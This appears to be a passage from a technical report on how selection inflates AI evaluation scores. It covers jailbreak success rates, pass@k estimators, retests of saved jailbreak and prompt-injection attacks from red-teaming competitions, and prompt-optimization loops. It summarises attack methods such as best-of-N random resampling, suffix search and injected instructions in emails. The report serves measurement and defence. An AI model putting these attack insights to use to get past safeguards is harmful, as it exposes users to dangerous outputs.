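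Most systems fall between these extremes. Suppose the model always answers 60% of the possible questions correctly, never answers 20% correctly, and gets the remaining 20% right half the time. The average is still 70%, but about 24% of the noise variance comes from randomness in the responses and 76% from which questions were chosen for the test. On average, the winner's score will fall by about 2.5 points if the developer reruns it on the same questions and by the full 10 on new questions.

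### "This happened once"

An evaluator who knows which candidate won can still make three different claims: that something happened once, that the candidate succeeds at some rate p, or that a person with N attempts succeeds at some rate q.

A claim that an AI system can produce a dangerous answer needs no rate, because one real example is enough to show it, however many attempts it took. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often use red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its faults, as this kind of "existence proof".

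A recent mathematical result is an example of selection that needs no statistical retest. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's AI, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody needed to know how many earlier attempts had failed. Luck can help someone find a proof but can't make an invalid one valid, so a statistical retest would have no inflation to remove.

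The claim needed a sound check, meaning one that doesn't accept false results. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Finally, several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland's log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also records that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in the code.

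These repeated runs were meant to catch a faulty checker, a bad build or a wrongly stated theorem. They don't estimate how often anything succeeds, although they can look like a retest.

Soundness matters more as the search gets larger. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a thousand, someone who runs 1,000 bad candidates through it has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that verifiers that are sound, hard to game and need few resources to run exist today only in formal domains, such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games. A claim that a chatbot once gave working instructions for something dangerous therefore usually needs an expert to examine the answer, because a judge model may have wrongly accepted it.

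Even a verified success gives little information about a success rate. No one can tell from the certified proof how likely the same model would be to find it again, or to solve another problem of similar difficulty.

### "This candidate succeeds at rate p"

A claim about a candidate's success rate is most exposed to the winner's curse, so it needs fresh data that matches the claim. "This prompt gets a harmful answer to this request 40% of the time" needs new responses to the same request. "This prompt works on 40% of harmful requests" needs new requests, and "this configuration solves 40% of programming tasks" needs new tasks.

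A prompt's success rate can also change with the model's settings or the judge, so a rate reported without those details is hard for others to reproduce.

### "Someone with N attempts succeeds at rate q"

Attackers can try again when a model refuses, and programmers can ask for another version when code fails. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

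q = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In jailbreak tests, the *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge decides an attack drew a harmful answer. ASR@N allows N attempts per request. Evaluators of coding and mathematics call the same quantity pass@k, with k attempts per task.

For a set of requests, the evaluator must apply the formula to each request and then average the results. Applying it to the average p can greatly overestimate the success rate. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts will succeed on 63% of them. If instead one request in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts will succeed on only 10% of the requests.

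The evaluator doesn't know each p and has to estimate it. The obvious method is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warned that this is biased. The estimate is too low on average, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^N bends downward: overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples per task, count the c correct ones and compute

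pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With one success in ten samples and k = 5, half of the possible groups include the success, so the estimate is 50%. The obvious method gives 41%.

This estimator needs at least k samples per task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that it assumes independent draws for the same prompt, and warns against using the number of test cases for one program as n, which counts separate attempts to write the program.

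Selection pushes the estimate the other way, and the effect can be much larger. In the earlier example, an attack prompt succeeded in six of ten tries and beat 199 others. If all ten tries were on one request, putting 60% into the formula gives a 94% chance that an attacker using the prompt succeeds within three new tries. But its expected rate was only 35%, and averaging the formula's result over the prompt's plausible rates gives a 70% chance.

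Some users need every attempt to work. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) also studies Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. A system that succeeds on 90% of attempts at a task is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times. Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates Pass^k on average, because the curve p^k bends upward.

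### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. They count the successes for each request and find the beta distribution of true rates that best explains the counts. One of its two parameters, α, controls how quickly the share of unbroken requests shrinks as attempts increase. They then extend the measured rate at n attempts to a larger number N:

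ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

If 100 attempts break 80% of requests, the predicted rate for 1,000 attempts is 92% when α is 0.4 and 84% when α is 0.1.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Predictions from the obvious method differed from the measured ASR@1000 by 12.04 percentage points on average, and those from their method by 1.66. In one case, randomly changing the letters and capitals in requests to GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 92.6% of them within 1,000 tries. The obvious method had predicted 77.2% and their method 89.4%.

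The same tests show why a single-attempt rate is a poor guide to repeated attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random letter changes were less successful at first than a model trained to write attack suffixes, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, with the same judge, the success rate was 92.6% for the random changes and 75.2% for the trained model.

Extrapolation depends on requests that rarely succeed, and a small sample gives the least information about these. After 100 failures, we can't distinguish a request that never works from one that works once in 10,000 tries. A beta distribution assumes that every request works some of the time, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. The experiments support predictions for ten times as many attempts as were sampled, which is far fewer than a million.

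Tironi and colleagues use a mixture of beta distributions, which can fit more varied patterns. On mathematics and science benchmarks, they used ten trials per task to predict performance over 60. For Pass^60, the average error was 4.9 points, compared with 11.9 for the obvious method. They recommend the direct C(n, k) estimator whenever there are at least k trials, and the fitted model only when k exceeds the number of trials. Their method also provides confidence intervals. With 30 problems from a mathematics contest and five trials each, the 95% intervals for performance over 60 trials were 25 to 30 points wide.

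### Comparing 392 attempts with one

Chouldechova and colleagues show how published jailbreak results can mix up these claims, using a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues as an example. That study reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request.

The two percentages measured different things. For GCG, the researchers ran 500 steps of search and then drew one response. For the new attack, they drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge to evaluate. The 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% is a single-attempt rate. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.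 Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the strings produced during its search.

They then tested whether the sampling settings themselves made Llama 2 less safe, drawing 49 responses per request under each setting. The single-attempt rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the responses are), but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures the chance of success fell for many requests, while for others it rose from almost zero to a small chance. A 2% chance per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts, so the average single-attempt rate can stay the same while the best-of-49 rate climbs.

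Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but sent the plain requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of these jailbreaks may have come from the extra attempts. The 83% figure also does not measure how dangerous the model was, because some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-K rate for a new jailbreak show that it beats K resamples of the plain request.

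### Reporting the maximum

Evaluators have good reason to report the worst output found in many attempts. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that so many people use language models that even a low probability of harm can have severe consequences. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million responses, ten million responses will contain about ten. One useful answer may be enough for an attacker, so the prompt doesn't need to be reliable. An evaluation that draws a single response per request will miss most of this risk.

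The argument justifies measuring the maximum, but not presenting it as an ordinary success rate. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that taking more samples raises the attack success rate, and they compare attacks at equal amounts of compute for that reason. "At least one harmful answer to 83% of requests within 50 attempts" is clearer than "an attack success rate of 83%", which omits the number of attempts, so many readers will assume it was one.

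A clearly labelled maximum over N attempts isn't inflated just because it is a maximum. If an evaluator fixes the attack in advance, making N attempts on each new request will give the same rate on average, provided the judge makes no errors. The winner's curse applies when an evaluator measures ASR@N for twenty attacks and reports the highest. The winning attack then needs a retest with N new attempts per request.

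### Who picks the best answer?

A pass@k score counts a task as solved if any of the k answers is correct. Chen and colleagues describe this as letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the answer. Some users have something close to an oracle. A programmer may have a good set of tests, and an attacker may recognize a useful answer immediately. Someone who asks a medical question usually can't tell which of five answers is right, so pass@5 overstates how often that person will end up with a correct one.

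In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a coding model solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples, choosing the answer that the model rated most probable raised this to 44.5%, while choosing with the official tests raised it to 77.5%. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Jie Hu, 2026) compared several selection methods on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. A model wrote five programs for each task, and every method chose among the same five.

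| Method of choosing | Tasks solved | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first program | 72.3% | 0% |
| Ask a different language model | 74.3% | 17% |
| Run tests written by a model | 75.0% | 23% |
| Ask a language model of the same family | 75.8% | 30% |
| Run the public tests supplied with the task | 80.5% | 69% |
| Use the answer key | 84.1% | 100% |

Only the method in the last row is unavailable in real use. The language models gained less partly because they sometimes replaced a correct program with a wrong one. The selector from the same family did this on 98 tasks, and replaced a wrong program with a correct one on 199. The public tests corrected 235 tasks and never replaced a correct program with a wrong one.

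A judge whose scores track reference ratings across many prompts can still be poor at picking the best response to a single prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but much of that came from agreement about which prompts had good responses. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and choosing the top-scoring response achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so the top response nearly always tied with another. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share from 21% to 61%, although that test included some very easy pairs.

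When scores are normally distributed, the share of the possible gain that a selector captures equals its correlation with true quality. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* confirms this in a simulation, where a selector with a correlation of 0.5 achieved about half the possible gain even when choosing among 4,096 candidates. The rule follows from the earlier model of screen scores, in which h² is the square of this correlation. A correlation of 0.5 gives an h² of 0.25, so three quarters of the winner's lead in the selector's own scores is noise.

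A developer whose product will generate five answers and pick one should therefore treat the generator and selector as a single configuration. Its true rate is the share of new tasks for which it picks a correct answer. The developer should use the answer key to grade the final answer but not to choose it.

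## What happens to jailbreak success rates on retest

People usually add a jailbreak prompt to a collection because it worked, often only once. The prompt is like a hit in a screening experiment, and sending it to the same model again is the confirmatory test. In studies since 2024 that ran this test, 15% to 74% of repeat attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of attack.

### Sending a successful prompt again

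In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that sends a model random variants of a harmful request until one draws a harmful answer. They then sent each text variant that had worked to the same model 100 more times.

| Model | Worked again at temperature 1 | Worked again at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
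| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

Each variant had succeeded on its only previous try, so its screen score was 100%. At temperature 1, that score was therefore inflated by between 54 and 85 percentage points. The models all date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how safe current models are.

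The average success rate is similar at the two temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts are spread differently. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives its most likely response, and most prompts worked nearly every time or failed nearly every time, so an average of 50% means that about half the prompts are reliable. At temperature 1, many prompts had success rates in between.

These results don't refute the attack's headline rates. Hughes and colleagues reported that the attack broke 78% of 159 harmful requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They counted a request as broken if at least one of up to 10,000 variants drew a harmful answer, and they checked the flagged answers by hand. An attacker keeps that answer even if the same prompt fails the next day. Retesting the 78% rate would take up to 10,000 new attempts on every request.

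Based on the resampling, someone who obtained the saved prompts and sent each one once to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would break about 36% of the requests on average (46% of 78%), not 78%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure would be about 7%.

### What a retest of one-time successes measures

Suppose a tester tries each of many prompts once and keeps the ones that work. A prompt with true rate p becomes a hit with probability p. The probability that it becomes a hit and then works again is p². The share of hits that work again is therefore

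retest rate = E[p²] / E[p]

where E means the average over all the prompts tried, including the failures. If the true rates have mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of p² is μ² + s², so the retest rate is also μ + s²/μ.

In the earlier example, true rates followed a Beta(1,9) distribution, with a mean of 10% and a variance of 0.0082. The expected retest rate is 0.10 + 0.0082/0.10, or about 18%, nearly twice the average prompt's rate. Out of 1,000 prompts, about 100 work the first time. About 18 of those work again, and the other 82 fail. Even a prompt that worked on both of its first two tries has an expected success rate of only 25%.

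The number of other prompts that failed doesn't affect a successful prompt's expected success rate on retest if all the prompts come from the same distribution. But a long search often means the request is difficult, in which case success rates may be lower for all the prompts.

The retest rate depends heavily on how unequal the prompts are. All four sets of prompts below have the same overall success rate.

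| True rates of the prompts | Overall rate | Retest rate of the hits |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 10% of the time | 10% | 10% |
| Beta(1,9) distribution | 10% | 18% |
| One in five works half the time, the rest never | 10% | 50% |
| One in ten always works, the rest never | 10% | 100% |

If all the prompts are equally good, the ones that succeed at first do so by luck and should do no better on retest than the ones that failed. A retest success rate far above the overall rate means that a small share of the prompts accounts for much of the success.

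Hits can also occur when the request is unaltered, as Chouldechova and colleagues found. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, half of the requests had at least one response that a judge model classified as a success. A tester who added a useless jailbreak to the same requests could get about as many hits.

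### Reruns of attacks from competitions and simulated battles

Attacks that people write and refine tend to keep working on retest more reliably than random variants do. The best evidence comes from public competitions in *prompt injection*, where an attacker tries to make an AI agent break its instructions, for example by hiding text in an email or web page the agent will read.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers then selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, a total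 of 2,679, and ran each one once against every model it could be used on, including the one it had originally worked on.

Many attacks failed when retested on their original model. But at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack. The three Claude models had overall success rates of 0.5% to 1.3%.

A low overall success rate can coexist with a small number of fairly reliable attacks, which a defender who looks only at the overall rate will miss. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed and 50% of the successes work again on retest. By the retest formula, the successful attacks have an average true success rate of 50%. At most 4% of attempts can have a true rate of 25% or higher, because 4% of attempts succeeding a quarter of the time would already produce the whole 1%. Yet these attempts must account for at least a third of the successes. If they accounted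 for less, the average could not reach 50%, even if every one of them always worked.

The calculation is only a rough guide to the competition. Participants chose which attempts to submit for judging, so the overall rate may leave out some successes. They also learned from earlier attempts and could reuse a successful attack with small changes. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that running each attack only once may give unreliable results.

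*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes an earlier, larger Gray Swan competition, in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The organizers checked the successes with a stricter judge, then chose about 4,700 to rerun on 19 models. The attacks generally worked best on the models they had originally succeeded against. One attack per scenario broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attacks per scenario broke nearly all of them for most models, so it matters little to someone with ten attacks that any one of them often fails.

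Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replaced the human participants with language models. In each of 945 simulated battles, an attacking model had up to 15 rounds to make a defending model break a rule. The defender started afresh in every round, while the attacker could see the earlier rounds. Attackers won 11.4% of the battles. Jain and colleagues replayed the input sequences from 62 winning battles three times against each of three models.

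Against the original model, 125 of 186 replays succeeded, or 67%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 76%. The rate was 44% for Claude Opus 4.6, 69% for GPT-5.4 and 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each replay tried the saved inputs until one succeeded, so an input that had failed in the original battle could succeed this time. The 67% is therefore probably higher than the success rate of the winning inputs alone.

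A high retest rate also doesn't prove that the attacks were unusually good. Some scenarios were much easier than others. Four of the 21 produced 70 of the 108 wins. In an easy scenario, almost any competent attack will work, both at first and on retest. To find out how much better a saved attack is, a tester would need to compare it with new attacks on the same scenario.

Jain and colleagues also provide a small example of regression to the mean. After seeing the first results, they chose three scenarios for a larger test with 20 new battles per pair of models. In the first test, the most vulnerable model in each scenario had lost 9 (60%), 8 (53%) and 2 (13%) of its 15 battles. In 60 new battles each, the same models lost 50%, 43% and 7%. All three rates fell, as expected when results are picked for being high, although with only 15 battles per model in the first test, no single drop is remarkable.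 The same model remained the most vulnerable in each scenario. Because the attackers wrote new attacks each time, the retest measured the models' weaknesses rather than the success of particular prompts.

### Retests on other models

A prompt that fails on a different model may have been lucky the first time, or the second model may be harder to attack. Jain and colleagues found that replays succeeded 67% of the time against the original model and 12% of the time against other models. Sequences that had jailbroken GPT-5.4 worked in 26 of 36 replays against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but sequences that had jailbroken Gemini worked in 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4.

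Dziemian and colleagues found the same asymmetry. The 44 selected attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had fooled Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus. To know how much luck contributed to a success, a tester therefore has to rerun the prompt on the original model.

Testing on other models is still useful for checking whether the selected prompts are more effective or were just lucky. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built a pool of attack prompts and ranked them by how many of four small models each one jailbroke. They then tested 500 top-ranked prompts on ten models that were not used in the ranking. These prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Luck on the four small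 models can't explain this 29-point advantage, because it would not have carried over to the other ten. However, the underlying requests were the same, so the experiment doesn't show how well the prompts would work on new requests.

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that after the release of a public archive of jailbreak prompts, the success rate of one attack's saved prompts on GPT models fell substantially, to about 5% in June 2024, probably because of safety patches. An evaluator who first tested the prompts before the patches could easily mistake this drop for regression to the mean.

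Rerunning an attack method is different from resending its saved prompts, because the method searches for new prompts each time. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports results for new implementations of 30 published attacks on ten models. Twenty of the attacks succeeded on at least half of the requests for six or more models, and the strongest exceeded 90% on up to eight. Methods can therefore remain effective even if many of the prompts they produce would fail when sent again.

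### Ten harmful verdicts instead of one

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a jailbreak prompt as successful only if a judge gives a harmful verdict in all k evaluations. They tested four attack methods on five open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe content. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

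Passing ten times in a row is a harder test than passing once, so the gap between the two rates doesn't support Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that single-verdict rates are too high by that amount. Like Pass^k with k = 10, the harder test turns a true rate of 90% into 35%, whereas a single verdict per prompt gives the correct 90% on average. Averaging the ten verdicts would give a more precise estimate of the same rate.

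If p is a prompt's chance of a harmful verdict, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowers the success rate by E[p] − E[p¹⁰]. The size of the drop depends on how many prompts get inconsistent verdicts. In the example where the rate fell from 96% to 80%, it would have fallen to 66% if every prompt had a 96% chance. Most of the prompts were therefore probably judged harmful nearly every time, and a minority were borderline.

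The inconsistency came from the judge. With the judge at temperature 0, ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one in every combination. That would be very unlikely if the target model had written a new response each time, so the judge apparently scored one response ten times rather than ten separate responses. A judge at temperature 0 can also make the same mistake all ten times.

Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for an attack that had to pass ten times. Because the judge's settings can change the rate this much, the rate isn't a good correction for luck in the attack.

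Some of the comparisons are also noisy. Monteuuis and colleagues attribute part of a 50-point spread between random seeds to using only ten evaluation prompts, so that one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points, although the paper's appendix gives 1,000 prompts for its confidence intervals. All the target models were open-weight and had fairly limited safety training, so the effect may differ in size for the leading commercial models.

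The all-ten criterion would suit a claim that an attack is dependable, but the evaluator would have to draw ten new responses to support that claim.

### An attack's best setting and its average setting

Many attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often report the success rate of the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting how far the best setting is from the average:

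variant sensitivity = (best rate − average rate) / best rate

The measure is 0 if all settings work equally well, and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Maple and colleagues also report *union coverage*, the share of requests for which at least one setting works. They tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 harmful requests.

| Attack and model | Settings | Best | Average | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
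|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Most of the gap between the best and average scores is probably real, although all the scores come from the same requests and nobody retested the winner. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the 36 scores have a standard deviation of 24 points, while the noise from testing on 100 requests is typically about 3 points. The resulting h² is about 0.99, so only about one point of the winner's 65-point lead over the average would be luck. The runner-up scored 80%, which is close enough that the inflation might be two points. On new requests of the same kind, the best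 setting should still score about 80%, compared with the average of 16%.

The average also depends on which settings the researchers include. Six of the 36 settings scored between 49% and 81%, and the other 30 scored 28% or less. For those six alone, the average would be 66% and the variant sensitivity would be 0.19. Someone could make an attack look more or less sensitive by adding or removing settings that hardly work.

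One objection to reporting averages is that a real attacker would use the best setting. Maple and colleagues agree that the best rate is worth reporting, but argue that it misses requests that only other settings can break. Union coverage includes those requests, but it allows up to 36 attempts per request, compared with one for the best setting. If the model's responses vary, 36 tries with the best setting would probably also break more than 81% of the requests. A comparison with equal numbers of attempts would show how much the variety of settings adds.

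The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks better. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B. The first led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five, which also meant simplifying the first attack's search, the first trailed by 50 points. A winning attack can therefore lose its lead when retested with fewer attempts, even if luck played no part in the original result.

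## What happens to capability scores on fresh tasks

Capability scores, such as the share of mathematics problems a system solves, also tend to fall on fresh tasks, but by widely varying amounts. Estimated inflation ranges from under a tenth of a point for the leader of one large benchmark to about 20 points for a system that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and tested them on the same 16 items.

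### Choosing among prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured how much choosing the best of many prompts on a small set of labelled examples inflates the score. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence is subjective and what a news story is about. The study recorded which items two small language models got right under each of more than 100 prompts. A researcher can use these records to repeat the selection many times with different numbers of prompts and items, without running the models again.

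Inflation grew with the number of prompts and fell roughly with the square root of the number of items. With 100 prompts and 100 items, it reached 8.8 points on the subjectivity task. Replays with the same numbers of prompts and items as a live prompt search reproduced the inflation measured in that search on all three tasks.

The study estimates that its pool of prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts, which is hard to reconcile with 8.8 points of inflation. A score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so the best of three or four independent prompts would be inflated by about 5 points at most. Inflation of 8.8 points would take at least sixteen independent prompts. The 8.8 is the safer figure because it is a direct measurement.

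Developers often care more about the gain over their starting prompt than about the winning score itself. An error in the starting prompt's score can make that gain look larger or smaller. In one run of *SPLICE* (2026), a prompt search method, accuracy at rating the sentiment of film reviews rose from 54.0% to 59.9% on the items used for selection. On separate test items, the starting prompt scored 56.2% and the winner 56.3%. The selection items therefore overstated the gain by 5.8 points, because the winner scored 3.6 points higher on them than on the test items and the starting prompt scored 2.2 points lower. *SPLICE* takes its headline results from test items, so they don't have this bias.

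Other searches kept more of their gains. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the selection items and 5.2 on test items, about two thirds as much. The gains were nearly equal on the exam benchmark MMLU, at 2.9 and 2.6 points, but were 15.0 and 8.9 on the other benchmarks. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the selection items, nine also improved on the test items and three each got one more test item wrong. The optimizer had seen its mistakes on the selection items, so some of the lost gain may come from fitting the prompts to those items, not just from luck.

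*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) selected a prompt on 24 research tasks and retested it on 500 tasks that shared no topics with them. The average reward rose from 0.702 with the original prompt to 0.781 with the new one, a clear gain but smaller than on the 24 tasks. The study attributes the smaller gain to selecting the prompt on few tasks with a noisy judge.

The gap can also be negligible. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) used 150 hospital discharge notes to refine prompts for extracting facts, then checked the prompts on 150 other notes. The score, which measured how well extractions from different prompts agreed, hardly changed. It was a median over many extracted fields, so a few fields that scored high by chance would have had little effect on it.

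Estimates of inflation also depend on what the winner is compared with. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The winning score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Their reference is a weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts, and a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight. Much of the gap may therefore be a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one.

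In a fairer comparison from the same study, the researchers chose the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Averaged over ten such splits, the held-out score was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the score of a winner chosen and scored on all the questions. This gap may slightly overstate the inflation, because choosing on only half the questions tends to pick a slightly worse prompt.

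### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

Inflation is much larger when a system repeats the selection many times on a very small test set. In the loop that Hu and Tang studied, a language model starts with a one-sentence instruction. In each round, it receives the current instruction and four mistakes made under it, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on the same test items every round, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. After 20 rounds, the loop has tried up to 80 new versions.

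Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before running the main study. They used three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They measured real accuracy on 600 items that the loops never used. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

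| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 items, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high. On Banking77, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly, so a developer who looked only at the logs would have thought the instructions had improved. With 256 items, the final scores were only 1 to 5 points too high. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not clearly on the other two tasks.

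One reason for the large inflation is that most rewrites lowered accuracy. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on fresh items. On TREC, at least 75% of first-round rewrites were improvements, as expected when the starting instruction is a single sentence. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the instructions changed little. When good candidates are rare, more of the apparent winners are bad candidates that scored well by luck, just as most hits can be false in a compound library with few active compounds.

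The problem remained when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent instruction. Over the four planned runs with 16 items, the loops reported average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking77, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

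### How a lucky score blocks later improvements

Reusing the test items can also make a loop reject rewrites that are real improvements. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of the 16 items right, a score of 75%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% must get at least 13 right to replace it. If the rewrite's luck is independent of the current instruction's, it has only a 13% chance of doing so. If the current instruction had scored 10 out of 16, close to its true accuracy, the rewrite would have had a 49% chance of getting the 11 it needed.

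If the rewrite does get 13 right, its score is 81%, which is 16 points too high. The measured gain is still about 6 points, close to the real gain of 5, because luck inflated the old score by a similar amount. A log can therefore show a fairly accurate gain for the latest change while the score itself remains badly inflated.

Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*. Its strength depends on how much of the current instruction's luck carries over to a rewrite. Similar instructions tend to get many of the same items right, so a rewrite's score may already include some of that luck, which makes the rewrite easier to accept.

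The measurements are consistent with lock-in, but they don't prove it. In loops with 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction kept growing but slowed, averaging 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. Changes accepted after the first round also overstated their gains by less than the model for fresh items predicted.

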